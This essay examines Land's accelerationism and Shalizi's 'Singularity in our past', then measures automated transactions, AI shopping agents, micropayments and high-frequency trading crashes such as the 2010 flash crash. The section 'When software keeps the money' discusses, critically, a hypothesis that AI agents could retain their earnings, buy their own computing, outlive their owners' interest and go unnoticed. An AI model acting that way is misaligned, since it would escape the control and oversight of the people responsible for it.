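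Land replies to the charge of stagnation in *Re-accelerationism*, a post on his blog Xenosystems. By then he had moved to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of the far right, which he called "Accelerationism with a flat tire". He argued that capitalism would run away if nothing held it back, but that the political left has built a brake, which he calls "the Cathedral", his name for progressive institutions in general. It works as negative feedback, draining momentum from the economy and using it to expand itself. Such a control system can overshoot its target, correct, and overshoot the other way, which engineers call "hunting", and Land expected politics to swing in the same way.

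This explains why growth might disappoint, but it weakens Land's case considerably. If the brake works, there is no runaway yet, and Land concedes this by calling escape into an uncompensated runaway the "guiding objective". "Meltdown" describes a Singularity that had already captured the Earth, but the blog post treats it as a goal. Even the 2017 introduction claims only that reality has filled in the outline of the loop of commerce and industry "to some real highly consequential degree". On Land's own evidence, premise 4 of the argument in six premises (the process feeds on itself) may be true, but premise 5 (nobody can steer or stop it) looks doubtful.

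O'Sullivan thinks the main gap in accelerationism is that it doesn't explain who is supposed to do the accelerating. If capital needs no help, there is little point in writing manifestos for it, and if it does need help, it depends on people more than Land maintains. The owner of the website that reproduces Land's post sympathizes with Land's early work but thinks he is wrong about what holds acceleration back, since nationalism and fascism also try to return society to familiar forms. The owner thinks the machine is "currently losing".

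The most thorough case against Land is Tuomas's *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022), an article in the Lithuanian journal *Problemos*. Tuomas accepts that automation is real and that Land noticed it early, but argues that Land assumes where it is going without showing it. If capital has escaped human understanding, Land has no way of knowing that it is heading for a Singularity rather than nowhere in particular. The Diffractions Collective sees a similar inconsistency in how Land mocks people who believe that history has a fixed purpose, then gives history an inexorable direction of his own.

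Land could say that the direction needs no purpose behind it, just as water needs none to run downhill. If firms that improve their tools outgrow firms that do not, tools will on the whole improve. This is a fair explanation of why tools get better, but it does not show that the improvement will lead to a Singularity, because a process that has a direction can still stop.

Tuomas argues that the growth that was supposed to lead to superintelligence also heats the planet, and in 2022 he thought an ecological disaster was the likelier outcome. Bitcoin, which Land admires as money that needs no bank or government, takes enormous amounts of electricity to produce. Tuomas found no substantial discussion of climate in Land's work. A defender might give the usual answer that when a resource runs short, its price rises and investors look for a substitute. That works for coal or copper because their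 owners charge for them, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so damage to it has no price unless a government sets one. On Land's theory, a government that did so would be slowing the growth that is supposed to lead to superintelligence.

Tuomas's last objection is that capital still depends on human labour, and that workers can strike. Land's writings suggest he would reply that each strike gives owners another reason to automate, since "Meltdown" treats wages as a cost that drives firms to replace people with machines. The strength of the objection depends on how much work still needs people, which has been changing. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Tuomas wrote that machines were not yet cleverer than people and that the idea of a Singularity had faded in this century.

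A more basic worry is that Land's theory may be compatible with any outcome. He defines capital so that anything able to consistently feed the acceleration of history "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit without private investors or a stock market. If its rocket programme fed that acceleration, it was capital by this definition, and no achievement of a planned economy could count against Land. Slow growth would not count against him either, because he would put it down to the brake. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* interprets Land as holding that capitalism has consumed every attempt to lead the process beyond it, and on that reading political resistance would not count against him.

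Setting the definition aside, one can still test the part of Land's theory that claims trade and machinery reinforce each other and are becoming more tightly coupled. Several decades of rising investment without rising productivity would be evidence against it. Land's 1994 version of the theory was in one way better than his later one, because it named a year.

### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* fills less than a page, and he introduces it as a "semi-crank pet notion". The title is a physicist's joke. An event's past light-cone contains everything that could have affected it, so a Singularity in ours is one whose effects have already reached us. Shalizi lists six things that people expect of the Singularity and marks each one "Check" because the industrial revolution already had it. He gives no argument or evidence for any of the six.

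Shalizi's list opens with technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it. In 1865, for example, even an economist as able as William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's growth would falter as coal became more expensive, and he gave petroleum little weight. The pace of change also rose in the nineteenth century. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), the economist Brad DeLong agrees with Shalizi and notes that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning.

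Shalizi's next item is a "profoundly dis-orienting transformation" of human life, including its ecology, ways of thinking and social organization. This is the easiest item to accept. For most of history, DeLong writes, typical people farmed, herded, spun, wove and dug. In the richest cities, only a small and shrinking share of people still do this work, and most of them do it by controlling machines.

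The "annihilation of the age-old constraints of space and time" was already a stock phrase when the first railways were built. A message from London to New York took a week or more by ship until 1866, when engineers laid a lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic and cut the time to minutes. No later invention, including the Internet, has cut the delay for ordinary messages between those cities by as large a factor, if one compares the change from ship to telegraph with the change from telegraph to screen.

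Shalizi also counts the "fusion of humanity and machines" as having already happened, but the nineteenth century matches this criterion less closely than his others. Marx's factory worker kept pace with the machinery, and in 1909 the Italian Futurists were writing rapturously about men and motor cars. Kurzweil, however, envisions a physical and permanent merger of people with AI. Nothing in the nineteenth century comes close to that, since even factory workers left their machines in the evening.

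The most relevant item for markets is the creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control". Shalizi names two such systems, the self-regulating market and the modern bureaucracy, whether public or private, and applies to them Nietzsche's description of the state as the coldest of all cold monsters. They treat people, even those who make them up, like straw dogs, the figures that worshippers in ancient China honoured during a ceremony and then threw away. A clerk who rejects a claim because the form is incomplete may feel sorry for the applicant, but the office has no feelings and would reject the clerk's own claim on the same grounds.

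Finally, Shalizi sees in these networks an "implacable drive" to expand and draw in more of the world. He apologizes for the word "drive" but thinks "agenda" or "purpose" would make the networks sound too human. He describes them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". Land might have written most of that description, but not the denial of intelligence. Shalizi's argument doesn't require the networks to be intelligent, because he is listing the effects that people expect from a Singularity and does not claim that a superior mind produced them.

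Shalizi's closing date of 1918 is harder to defend than his list. Historians often end the "long nineteenth century" in 1914, when the First World War began, but he extends it to the end of the war. By then the richest countries had electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft and governments that could register, tax and conscript nearly everybody, but they did not have antibiotics, nuclear weapons or computers. DeLong also dates "the real singularity" to the years from 1776 to 1914, but he calls the transformation incomplete. When he wrote, at least a quarter of the world's 7.2 billion people still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and only a tenth lived in countries where average income was above $20,000 a year.

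### A curve that has already flattened

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson reached a similar conclusion from his mother's life. She was born in a small town on the Green River in Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city, which her family visited once a year by overnight steamboat after selling the tobacco crop. She read about the tenor Enrico Caruso in the newspaper before she heard him on a record that came by boat. In middle age she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding. Two weeks before she died, a daughter telephoned her from Thailand. Bisson doubts that anyone alive now will see as much change, and says that people of his generation will die in the world they were born into.

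Bisson describes the history of technology as an S-shaped curve. It began to climb about 500 years ago with printing and the voyages to America, steepened until the 1850s, shot up around 1900, and has been levelling off since. This is almost exactly where Land starts too, with the Renaissance and ocean navigation, but Land's curve goes to infinity and Bisson's goes flat. (Land does say that his dates follow a "logistic curve", which in mathematics is the name for Bisson's S. He may have been thinking of logistics.)

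The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, and nobody can be sure that growth is slowing until well after the bend. Bisson seems to be right that transport has levelled off, since modern airliners fly no faster than the jets of about 1960. He thought the same of computing, calling the iPod a refinement of the wind-up gramophone and writing that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". Yet Claude helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had known before. A different curve had started to rise after the one for travel flattened. This undermines Bisson's confidence that nothing comparable would follow the changes of his mother's lifetime, though his account of those changes still stands.

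### Companies and states as artificial agents

Shalizi treats markets and bureaucracies together. But a company or a government, unlike a market, has an address, a bank account and someone in charge, which makes it look much more like an agent, something that pursues its own goals.

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross made the comparison with AI explicit in his 2017 talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, calling companies "slow AI". He thought they already behave rather like the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Whatever they sell, companies must make money to survive, and they will go on doing so at other people's expense unless something stops them. In *The First Machine Intelligences* (2019), the computer designer Danny Hillis described states and corporations as hybrids of people and information technology.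 They can do things no individual could, and their goals are not always those of the people who founded them or work for them.

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman traces this idea back to Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial man in 1651. Runciman takes the description seriously. People built states and companies to make decisions for them and to outlive them. In 2015, for instance, the British government paid off bonds that went back in part to the collapse of the South Sea Company in 1720, a debt that nobody living had agreed to. Runciman calls the spread of such artificial persons the first Singularity. He therefore accepts much of what Shalizi says about the past, but he thinks AI may bring a second Singularity.

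The comparison shows that people have long lived among powerful artificial agents with goals of their own. It is less helpful on speed. A company's decisions take days or months and pass through employees who can object, leak documents or resign. Its owners can sell it and a court can break it up, as the US Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911, during what Shalizi considers the Singularity. A defender of Land would point out that the pieces of Standard Oil went on selling oil and that its founder, John D. Rockefeller, became richer. The state had controlled one company, but the oil market kept growing. If so, Stross's slow AIs are easier to stop than the market they trade in, and examples about companies give only limited support to a theory about markets.

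### Does the checklist prove too much?

An obvious objection to Shalizi is that his list is so broad that many earlier periods would also count as Singularities. Farming changed human ecology, thought and social organization at least as deeply as the steam engine did. The states that farming supported kept records, collected taxes and tried to expand, and imperial China had a formidable bureaucracy many centuries before Europe did.

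The list handles these cases better than one might expect. The change to farming took thousands of years, so it fails on rapid growth, and it neither abolished distance nor fused anybody with a machine. Imperial China clearly had the bureaucracy and perhaps the drive to expand, but its technology did not grow exponentially. Only the industrial revolution meets all six criteria, and even then only if fusion with machines is interpreted leniently. But some of the criteria describe industry in particular, so it is unsurprising that industry meets them.

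Another version of the objection is that Shalizi empties the word "Singularity" of its meaning. If the Singularity has already happened and ordinary life continued, nobody need worry about the next one. He would probably reply that he intended this. His post ends by asking why science fiction keeps placing "a pale mirage" of the Singularity in the future when the original is plainly visible in the past. He wants readers to see how strange the markets and offices around them already are, and to be less impressed by prophecies.

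Shalizi's argument works well against the looser meanings of "Singularity". Anyone who uses the word for a disorienting burst of technological change has to explain why the years from 1776 to 1918 don't qualify. But his list leaves out machines that design better machines, which are the core of Good's argument, and in the nineteenth century people did all the designing. The precedent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the industrial revolution as Shalizi dates it ended with a war that killed around ten million soldiers, in which railways, factories and government offices worked as intended.

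### Still running, or finished

Land and Shalizi both describe the market as inhuman and as expanding without a purpose, and neither expects it to be good for the people inside it. But Land thinks the market is still taking shape, while Shalizi thinks it finished doing so about a century ago and has operated ever since. Shalizi can therefore accept that trade and machinery are still growing without contradicting himself. He has since applied this view to AI, and with several colleagues has compared large AI models to markets and bureaucracies.

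The disagreement matters most for automated transactions. If Shalizi is right, software that buys and sells does the work of human clerks faster, but the market remains the same kind of system. Land thinks the people themselves hold the market back. When he wrote in "Meltdown" that "Man is something for it to overcome", he meant that people slow the market down because they need sleep, wages and time to think. If he is right, replacing them would not only save money but also remove one of the last limits on the feedback loop, and growth should speed up as exchanges come to need no human approval. Shalizi's theory gives no reason to expect such a change.

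## What counts as an automated transaction, and how many there are

Land expected growth to speed up once exchanges no longer had to wait for people. Whether that has begun depends partly on how much software already buys and sells on its own. This is also half of premise 1, the claim that machines carry out exchanges at a scale and speed that shut people out. Any exchange that no person approves counts as automated, from a bank paying the same rent every month to a program deciding what to buy, so a total means little without a breakdown by kind.

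### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, software carries out an order that a person gave. Suppose an office manager sets up a standing order for five kilos of a particular coffee from a particular shop at $90 a month. A program then places the order and pays. Each month's purchase is an automated transaction because nobody approves it, even though the software makes no decisions.

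At the middle degree, software chooses the terms under a person's rule. The manager tells an AI agent to keep the office stocked with coffee and spend no more than $100 at a time, and the agent picks the brand, the shop and the day. Shops and payment companies already support this. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes a Google system in which the user signs a digital "mandate" that sets out what an agent may do and its limits. The agents in Anthropic's office market worked this way. So did the two programs that drove up the price of the fly book, although those programs contained no AI.

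At the highest degree, software chooses what to seek. The manager gives the agent $1,000 a month and asks it to make the office a better place to work. It might buy coffee or desk lamps, or find that the staff would rather have a bicycle rack. The boundary between this degree and the one below is blurred, because a person still sets the broad aim, and even an instruction to "keep the kitchen stocked" leaves the agent to choose between coffee and tea.

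If the agent fills the basket but the manager clicks "buy", the transaction is not automated, because a person approved it. Most people who shop with AI still use it this way, the analyst Andrew Lipsman says in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026).

### Arthur's second economy

The "second economy" that W. Brian Arthur described in McKinsey Quarterly in 2011 consists mostly of software executing orders. His first example is airport check-in. Passengers used to hand paper tickets to a clerk, who registered them and checked in their luggage. By 2011 they put a card into a machine and had a boarding pass three or four seconds later. In those seconds computers check the flight, the passenger's travel history, the seat, lounge access and government security records, and may start adjusting the passenger count for the aircraft's balance. At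 the port of Rotterdam, people with clipboards used to register freight and phone ahead to its destinations. Now a portal scans the shipment's radio tags, and computers inform the shipper and the depots along the way and reroute the shipment if necessary.

Arthur compared this hidden activity to the roots of aspen trees, which run for about ten miles under each acre. He called it intelligent only in the biological sense that it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. He said he wasn't interested in predicting the singularity, but he thought the second economy might be the biggest economic change ever. What he called a rough calculation suggested that it would match the physical economy in size in about two decades, or around 2031.

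It is hard to say whether that forecast is on course, because most of these exchanges have no separate price. The cost of checking a seat, for example, is included in the ticket price. The airport example also shows that we can learn little about control by counting messages. Dozens of exchanges between computers follow from one person's decision to fly, and they would stop if people stopped flying. The Rotterdam system does a little more, because it chooses terms when it chooses a new route.

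### Machine traffic on the web

The best-known evidence that machines outnumber people online comes from companies that carry or guard web traffic. One of them, Cloudflare, handled more than 129 million requests a second at its busiest in 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Its *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) announced that more than half of Internet traffic is now non-human. IBM's *The web’s top user?* gives Cloudflare's figures in more detail, with bots (programs that visit websites automatically) making 57.6% of requests and people 42.4%. These percentages cover only requests for web pages, and VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that they exclude video, mobile apps, games and email.

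Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar total from separate data, with automated programs producing 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. The full report (Thales, 2026) attributes 40% of all traffic to "bad bots", such as those that try to take over accounts, and 13% to harmless programs such as search engines and AI crawlers. Imperva and Cloudflare both sell protection against bots, so they have a reason to stress the number, but the figures are plausible.

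Few of the automated requests counted are transactions in the ordinary sense. A crawler follows a procedure that somebody wrote to visit web pages and copy them, and the website often gets nothing in return. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models. On the podcast that IBM reports, Rynne Whitnah, who works on AI at the company, said that bots have in a sense outnumbered people online for a long time. Her colleague Sandi Besen added that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Those searches count as automated requests, even though a person asked the question.

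Agents that click links and fill in forms are closer to what premise 1 needs. The security company HUMAN Security found that traffic from these agents grew by 7,851% in a year (Fortune, 2026). But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarizes the same research, puts them at only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, with training crawlers making up most of the rest. AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network that year, according to VPNCentral. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that agents made less than one page request in a thousand, though this estimate is rough because the two companies watch different websites.

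### Advertising auctions

Advertising auctions are a much better example of machines dealing with machines. When someone opens a web page with space for an advertisement, software often offers the space to many advertisers at once, and their programs bid for it before the page finishes loading. Each advertiser has set a budget and described the customers it wants, but its program sets the amount to bid for each reader, and no person sees the individual bid.

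These auctions run on many companies' private systems, and reliable public totals are hard to find. A total would also be easy to misread. If a page has five ad spaces and forty programs bid for each, one reader sets off 200 bids, 195 of which lose. The five winning bids may cost the advertisers a few cents altogether.

The bidding programs now compete for a person's attention, but shopping agents could change this. Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, told Marketplace that bots are more consistent and rational than people, and the retail consultant Katherine Black expects advertisers to respond by bidding to offer an agent the lowest price. Software would then choose terms on both sides of a sale. Retailers have a reason to resist, since they make better margins on advertising than on goods. Amazon has blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta introduced in September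 2026.

### Payments too small to approve

Some of the clearest data on payments between programs come from x402, a system for paying in digital currency as part of a web request. A program requests something, such as data, from a server. The server returns a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed authorization to pay. An intermediary checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can inspect.

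In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Noah Hodge (2026) of the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs used that ledger to study who was paying. He counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. He then removed accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million, about half the original total.

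Even this remainder came mostly from ordinary scripts. A script that buys the same weather report every hour is only executing an order, but it leaves the same record on the ledger as an AI agent. Hodge therefore looked for small payments of varying amounts, assuming that an agent shops around. Under a strict test, 0.6% of the remaining money (about $150,000) might have come from agents, and under a permissive one, 7.5% (about $1.9 million). He concedes that he may have missed agents that use a single service repeatedly.

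Other counts differ widely because analysts exclude different transactions. In research with the data company Artemis, Visa excluded test payments and wash trades, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy, and found $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments up to April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give about 14 cents. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported volume of $24 million for one 30-day period with $3 million on the ledger and $1.6 million after wash trades were removed. The firm invests in digital currency, so it had little to gain from the smaller number. None of these figures covers digital currency as a whole, where trading programs move far larger sums.

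These payments do support premise 1 in one respect. CryptoSlate calculates that if a person's time is worth $25 an hour, confirming a payment by hand costs between 3 and 10 cents. People are shut out of approving 1-cent payments because their time costs more than the payment is worth, and that would be true even if the software were slow.

### What the shopping agents bought

AI agents had their first large test in November 2026, on the weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, when Americans start their Christmas shopping. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports 197 times as many agent orders on its network as in the previous year's season. Forter counted only orders that an agent placed itself, from finding the product to paying for it. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly.

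The multiple of 197 mostly reflects how few such orders there were in 2025, and the number is still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that agents placed about $20 million of orders over the weekend through Link, a digital wallet run by the payment company Stripe. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion that Stripe processed over the same weekend a year earlier. Link handles only part of Stripe's agent payments, but wider estimates are also small. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (iProUP, 2026). Bain's percentages imply that agents' purchases are about half the usual size, whereas Forter found them to be more than twice the usual size, so at least one of these samples is probably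 unrepresentative.

Some much larger figures count sales that AI influenced, whether or not it made the purchase. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Salesforce predicted AI would "influence" $75.8 billion of the week's online sales. Influence can mean that a shopper asked a chatbot about headphones and then bought a pair in the usual way. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a Visa survey in which 54% of American adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle the transaction. They have some reason for caution, as iProUP reports that when Visa had 22 agents each make 15 purchases, only 57% ended with a product that suited the user's needs.

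Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, pointed out that the technology was three months old and that its users were coming back. Agents spent 95% more through Link on Black Friday than on the Friday before. Between the same two days, all online retail spending in the United States rose by about 245%, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe figures quoted in COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. If Link is typical, agents' share of online spending was lower on Black Friday, the busiest day of the year, than it had been a week earlier.

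The shopping figures also show that ranking these systems by number of transactions is a mistake. At Forter's average price, $20 million is roughly 92,000 orders. Those orders were worth more than a third as much as all 198.9 million payments that Hodge counted, and each required an agent to find a product, compare it with others and fill in a form. When a program applies one person's rule a million times, the million transactions involve about one decision. A thousand negotiated contracts could easily involve more money and more decisions than a billion automatic messages.

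### When software keeps the money

*Maybe the Singularity is Already Here*, a short blog essay, suggests that the size of this traffic hardly matters. It argues that the Singularity begins "when AIs become companies" in an economic sense, which happens once one system, or several acting together, starts to accumulate resources in a way that keeps it going. The system doesn't need to be conscious or have legal rights. Digital currency would give it access to markets without a bank, and nobody would need to know its identity as long as it paid its bills.

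An agent with a budget stops when the money runs out or the owner withdraws it, but an agent that kept its earnings could rent its own computers, spend the profits on more of them, and keep running after its owner had lost interest. Land's loop starts with saving, so agents that save their earnings would connect automated transactions to premise 4 (the process feeds on itself) much more directly than any number of web requests could.

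The essay offers no evidence that this has happened, only a guess that there is already at least one investment fund "created, run by and for AIs". Software does pick the trades in some funds, but the profits go to human investors, so the essay would need evidence that a fund is run for AIs. It also says that we should not expect to know, so finding no evidence could never count against its claim.

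Agents today mostly hold permission to spend someone else's money. Digiday reports that Target's terms treat anything an agent buys as authorized by the shopper. Stripe lets some customers set aside a budget in digital currency for a shopping agent called Instinct, but Link issues a single-use virtual card for each purchase. Lincoln Murr, who runs AI products at the digital-currency exchange Coinbase, says the biggest obstacle to growth is that agents do not have wallets with money in them, COINTURK reports.

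The essay's claim about secrecy is better supported. Hodge found that the public registers where people can declare ownership of an agent are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants do not use them. An AI system that kept its own earnings could therefore go unnoticed. But he estimates that the agents he could identify on x402 together move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, or at most $132,000 a year.

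## Trading faster than people can react

Trading programs move far more money than shopping agents do, and have done so for much longer. By 2019, algorithms traded 92% of the volume in American shares, according to figures Henrichs and colleagues collected. Many of these programs only split up a sale a fund manager has ordered, but high-frequency traders let software choose what to buy and when. Estimates of their market share from 2006 to 2018 range from 26% to 61%.

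Finance is therefore the strongest evidence for premise 1. People are too slow to take part in the fastest trading, whereas they could approve one-cent payments if they thought it worth their time.

### From a price to an order

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Someone who wants to sell immediately sends an order that takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, until the order is filled. A large order can use up all the offers at the best price and continue at worse ones. How far the price moves depends on the quantity on offer in the book.

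Many high-frequency trades exploit the time it takes for a price change on one exchange to reach another. The E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, trades on an exchange in Chicago. SPY, a fund that follows the same index, trades mostly in data centres in New Jersey. Suppose a big buyer takes every E-mini on offer at the lowest price, so that the next one costs slightly more. The Chicago exchange publishes the change, and a trading firm's computer there relays it to New Jersey, where another trader's program is still offering SPY at the old price. The firm's program sends an order to buy, while the other program sends a cancellation. If the order arrives first, the firm gets SPY for slightly less than it is now worth.

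Traders call this sniping a stale quote. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found signs of it in E-mini trading records for 3 to 5 May 2010. When the fastest traders bought more than they sold in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for the following twenty. These traders made up just 16 of more than 15,000 accounts but did about a third of the trading.

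People still write the rules for such programs, limit how much they may hold and can switch them off. In the categories used for shopping agents, this is software that chooses the terms of a deal under a person's rule, and it needs no AI to do so. But nobody sees an order before it goes out. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* points out that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate. In 2012 a new chip could prepare a trade in 740 billionths of a second, so it could prepare almost 900,000 trades, one after another, in the time the grandmaster needs.

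### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known accident in automated trading, the flash crash of May 6, 2010, took minutes, which is slow by these standards. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

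Investors were already worried that day that Greece would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the offers to buy waiting in the E-mini's order book had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. (Press reports named the company as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the market.) It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold all 75,000 in twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

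The rule was flawed because high volume does not always mean high demand. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, identifies this as the feedback loop behind the crash.

A simplified calculation shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose the program sells 9 contracts for every 100 traded in the last minute, and traders resell each of them ten times. The sales and resales total 99 trades, slightly fewer than the original 100, so the loop slowly dies down. With eleven resales, the total is 108, and the volume grows every minute. So positive feedback can make a disturbance much larger without running away, and a small change in how traders behave can start or stop the runaway growth.

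By 2:41 the high-frequency traders held about 3,300 more contracts than they had started with, close to the most they ever held. They began to sell, and the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold SPY or the shares themselves, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7% in about fifteen seconds, and the waiting offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

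At 2:45:28 an automatic safety mechanism paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The trouble in individual shares was just beginning. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had systems that paused automatically after a sharp fall so that people could decide what to do. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and withdrew. Others traded by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. With almost nobody left to trade with, some orders to sell went through at a penny a share, and some orders to buy at $100,000. Dealers had posted these placeholder prices only because the rules required them to quote something. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. FOW's *Big E-Mini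 trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at very bad prices stood.

The regulators concluded that the fund's sale set off the crash and that high-frequency traders made it worse. The trading figures support the first conclusion. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, and investors who were adding to theirs bought a net total of about 50,000. The fund accounted for 35,000 of the sales. If it had waited and everyone else had traded the same way, buying would have slightly exceeded selling.

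Kirilenko and his co-authors had access to every account's trades in the E-mini. In a 2014 version of their paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version adds that those traders responded to prices during the crash in the same way as on the three days before. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. On this account, no high-frequency program malfunctioned, but programs that worked acceptably on a normal day made the crash worse. That is closer to premise 2 (their interactions produce behaviour nobody designed) than to premise 1.

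The market-data company Nanex disputes the official account. It found that the fund's program mostly offered contracts at set prices until buyers took them, and that most of its sales came after the price had hit bottom. That timing is consistent with the regulators' own figures, which show 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts still unsold at 2:45. But the 35,000 contracts sold in the thirteen minutes before then were a lot for a market that was running out of buyers.

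Someone at the fund could have stopped the program at any point in those twenty minutes, and someone had chosen a rule for it that ignored the price. Only the last fifteen seconds before the pause were too fast for a considered human response. The share market had almost the opposite problem, because control passed from machines back to people, who then couldn't cope.

### Crashes that last less than a second and a half

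Some much smaller crashes happen too fast for people to react. Neil Johnson and his colleagues found 18,520 of these mini flash crashes, in which a price moved at least ten times in one direction without moving back, and changed by more than 0.8% in total, within a second and a half. They happened about a dozen times per trading day across the market, and some lasted only 25 thousandths of a second.

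In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) base their argument more on a change in the pattern of events than on their number. Price movements often follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. If moves of 2% are a quarter as common as moves of 1%, then moves of 4% are a quarter as common as moves of 2%. Events lasting longer than a second fitted such a law well. When the researchers included shorter and shorter events, the fit broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. They suggested that crashes get a faster response because most investors own shares and have more to fear from a fall. They describe the change in pattern as a transition to an "all-machine phase".

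They explain it with a model of crowding. Each trader watches the last few price movements, recorded only as up or down, and picks whichever of its strategies has done best lately. There are 16 truly different strategies if traders look back three movements, and 2,048 if they look back ten. If 1,000 traders share 2,048 strategies, few act alike and their orders mostly cancel out. If they share 16, about 60 traders use each strategy, and they all buy or all sell at the same moment. Ten times as many traders produce price swings ten times as large in the crowded case, and about three times as large in the uncrowded one.

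Johnson argued that very fast programs have to be simple because they have no time to consult a long history, so they end up in the crowded case. In the university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), he called the result a "cyber mob". Nobody would have to plan such a mob, so it is a good example of premise 2 if the model is right.

The data do not show that this explanation is right. They contain prices but not traders' identities, so Johnson and his colleagues could not observe a crowd of programs selling together. The researchers did show that a crowd could produce such events, and that the pattern changes at roughly the speed where trading becomes too fast for people to react. They accepted that other explanations might fit, and that telling them apart might require data on who was trading. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging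 that's too fast for us* went much further, suggesting that rival bots in cyberwarfare could give rise to an advanced artificial intelligence. The model does not support this, since its programs crowd together because they are so simple.

### One order in a thin market

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) challenged the crowding theory most directly. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, a response to the 2012 version of Johnson's paper, they wrote that they thought a quirk of American regulation was responsible. They examined 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010.

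American shares trade on many exchanges at once, and a rule protects investors from getting a worse price on one exchange when a better one is displayed on another. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange. With an intermarket sweep order, a trader can send separate orders to fill those best prices and tell one exchange to fill the rest immediately. Suppose exchanges A and B both have buyers for a few hundred shares at $100. B also has buyers for another 5,000 shares at $99.99, while A's next bids are at $99.50, $99 and $98. A trader who sweeps both best prices and sends a large order to A will sell all the way down to $98. The rule permits this even though the bids at $99.99 on B go unfilled.

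Golub and his colleagues attributed 67.85% of the events to orders of this type. Another 4.64% unfolded similarly after an exchange automatically routed part of an ordinary order elsewhere. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%.

One of their examples is Goldman Sachs on 7 October 2008. Its shares fell $1.89, or 1.6%, on the New York Stock Exchange in less than 0.4 seconds, then immediately recovered. The fall took 58 trades totaling 86,000 shares. The percentage implies a share price of about $118, so somebody sold roughly $10 million of stock. The average trade was for about 1,500 shares and lowered the price by 3 cents. All but the first trade were marked as sweep orders.

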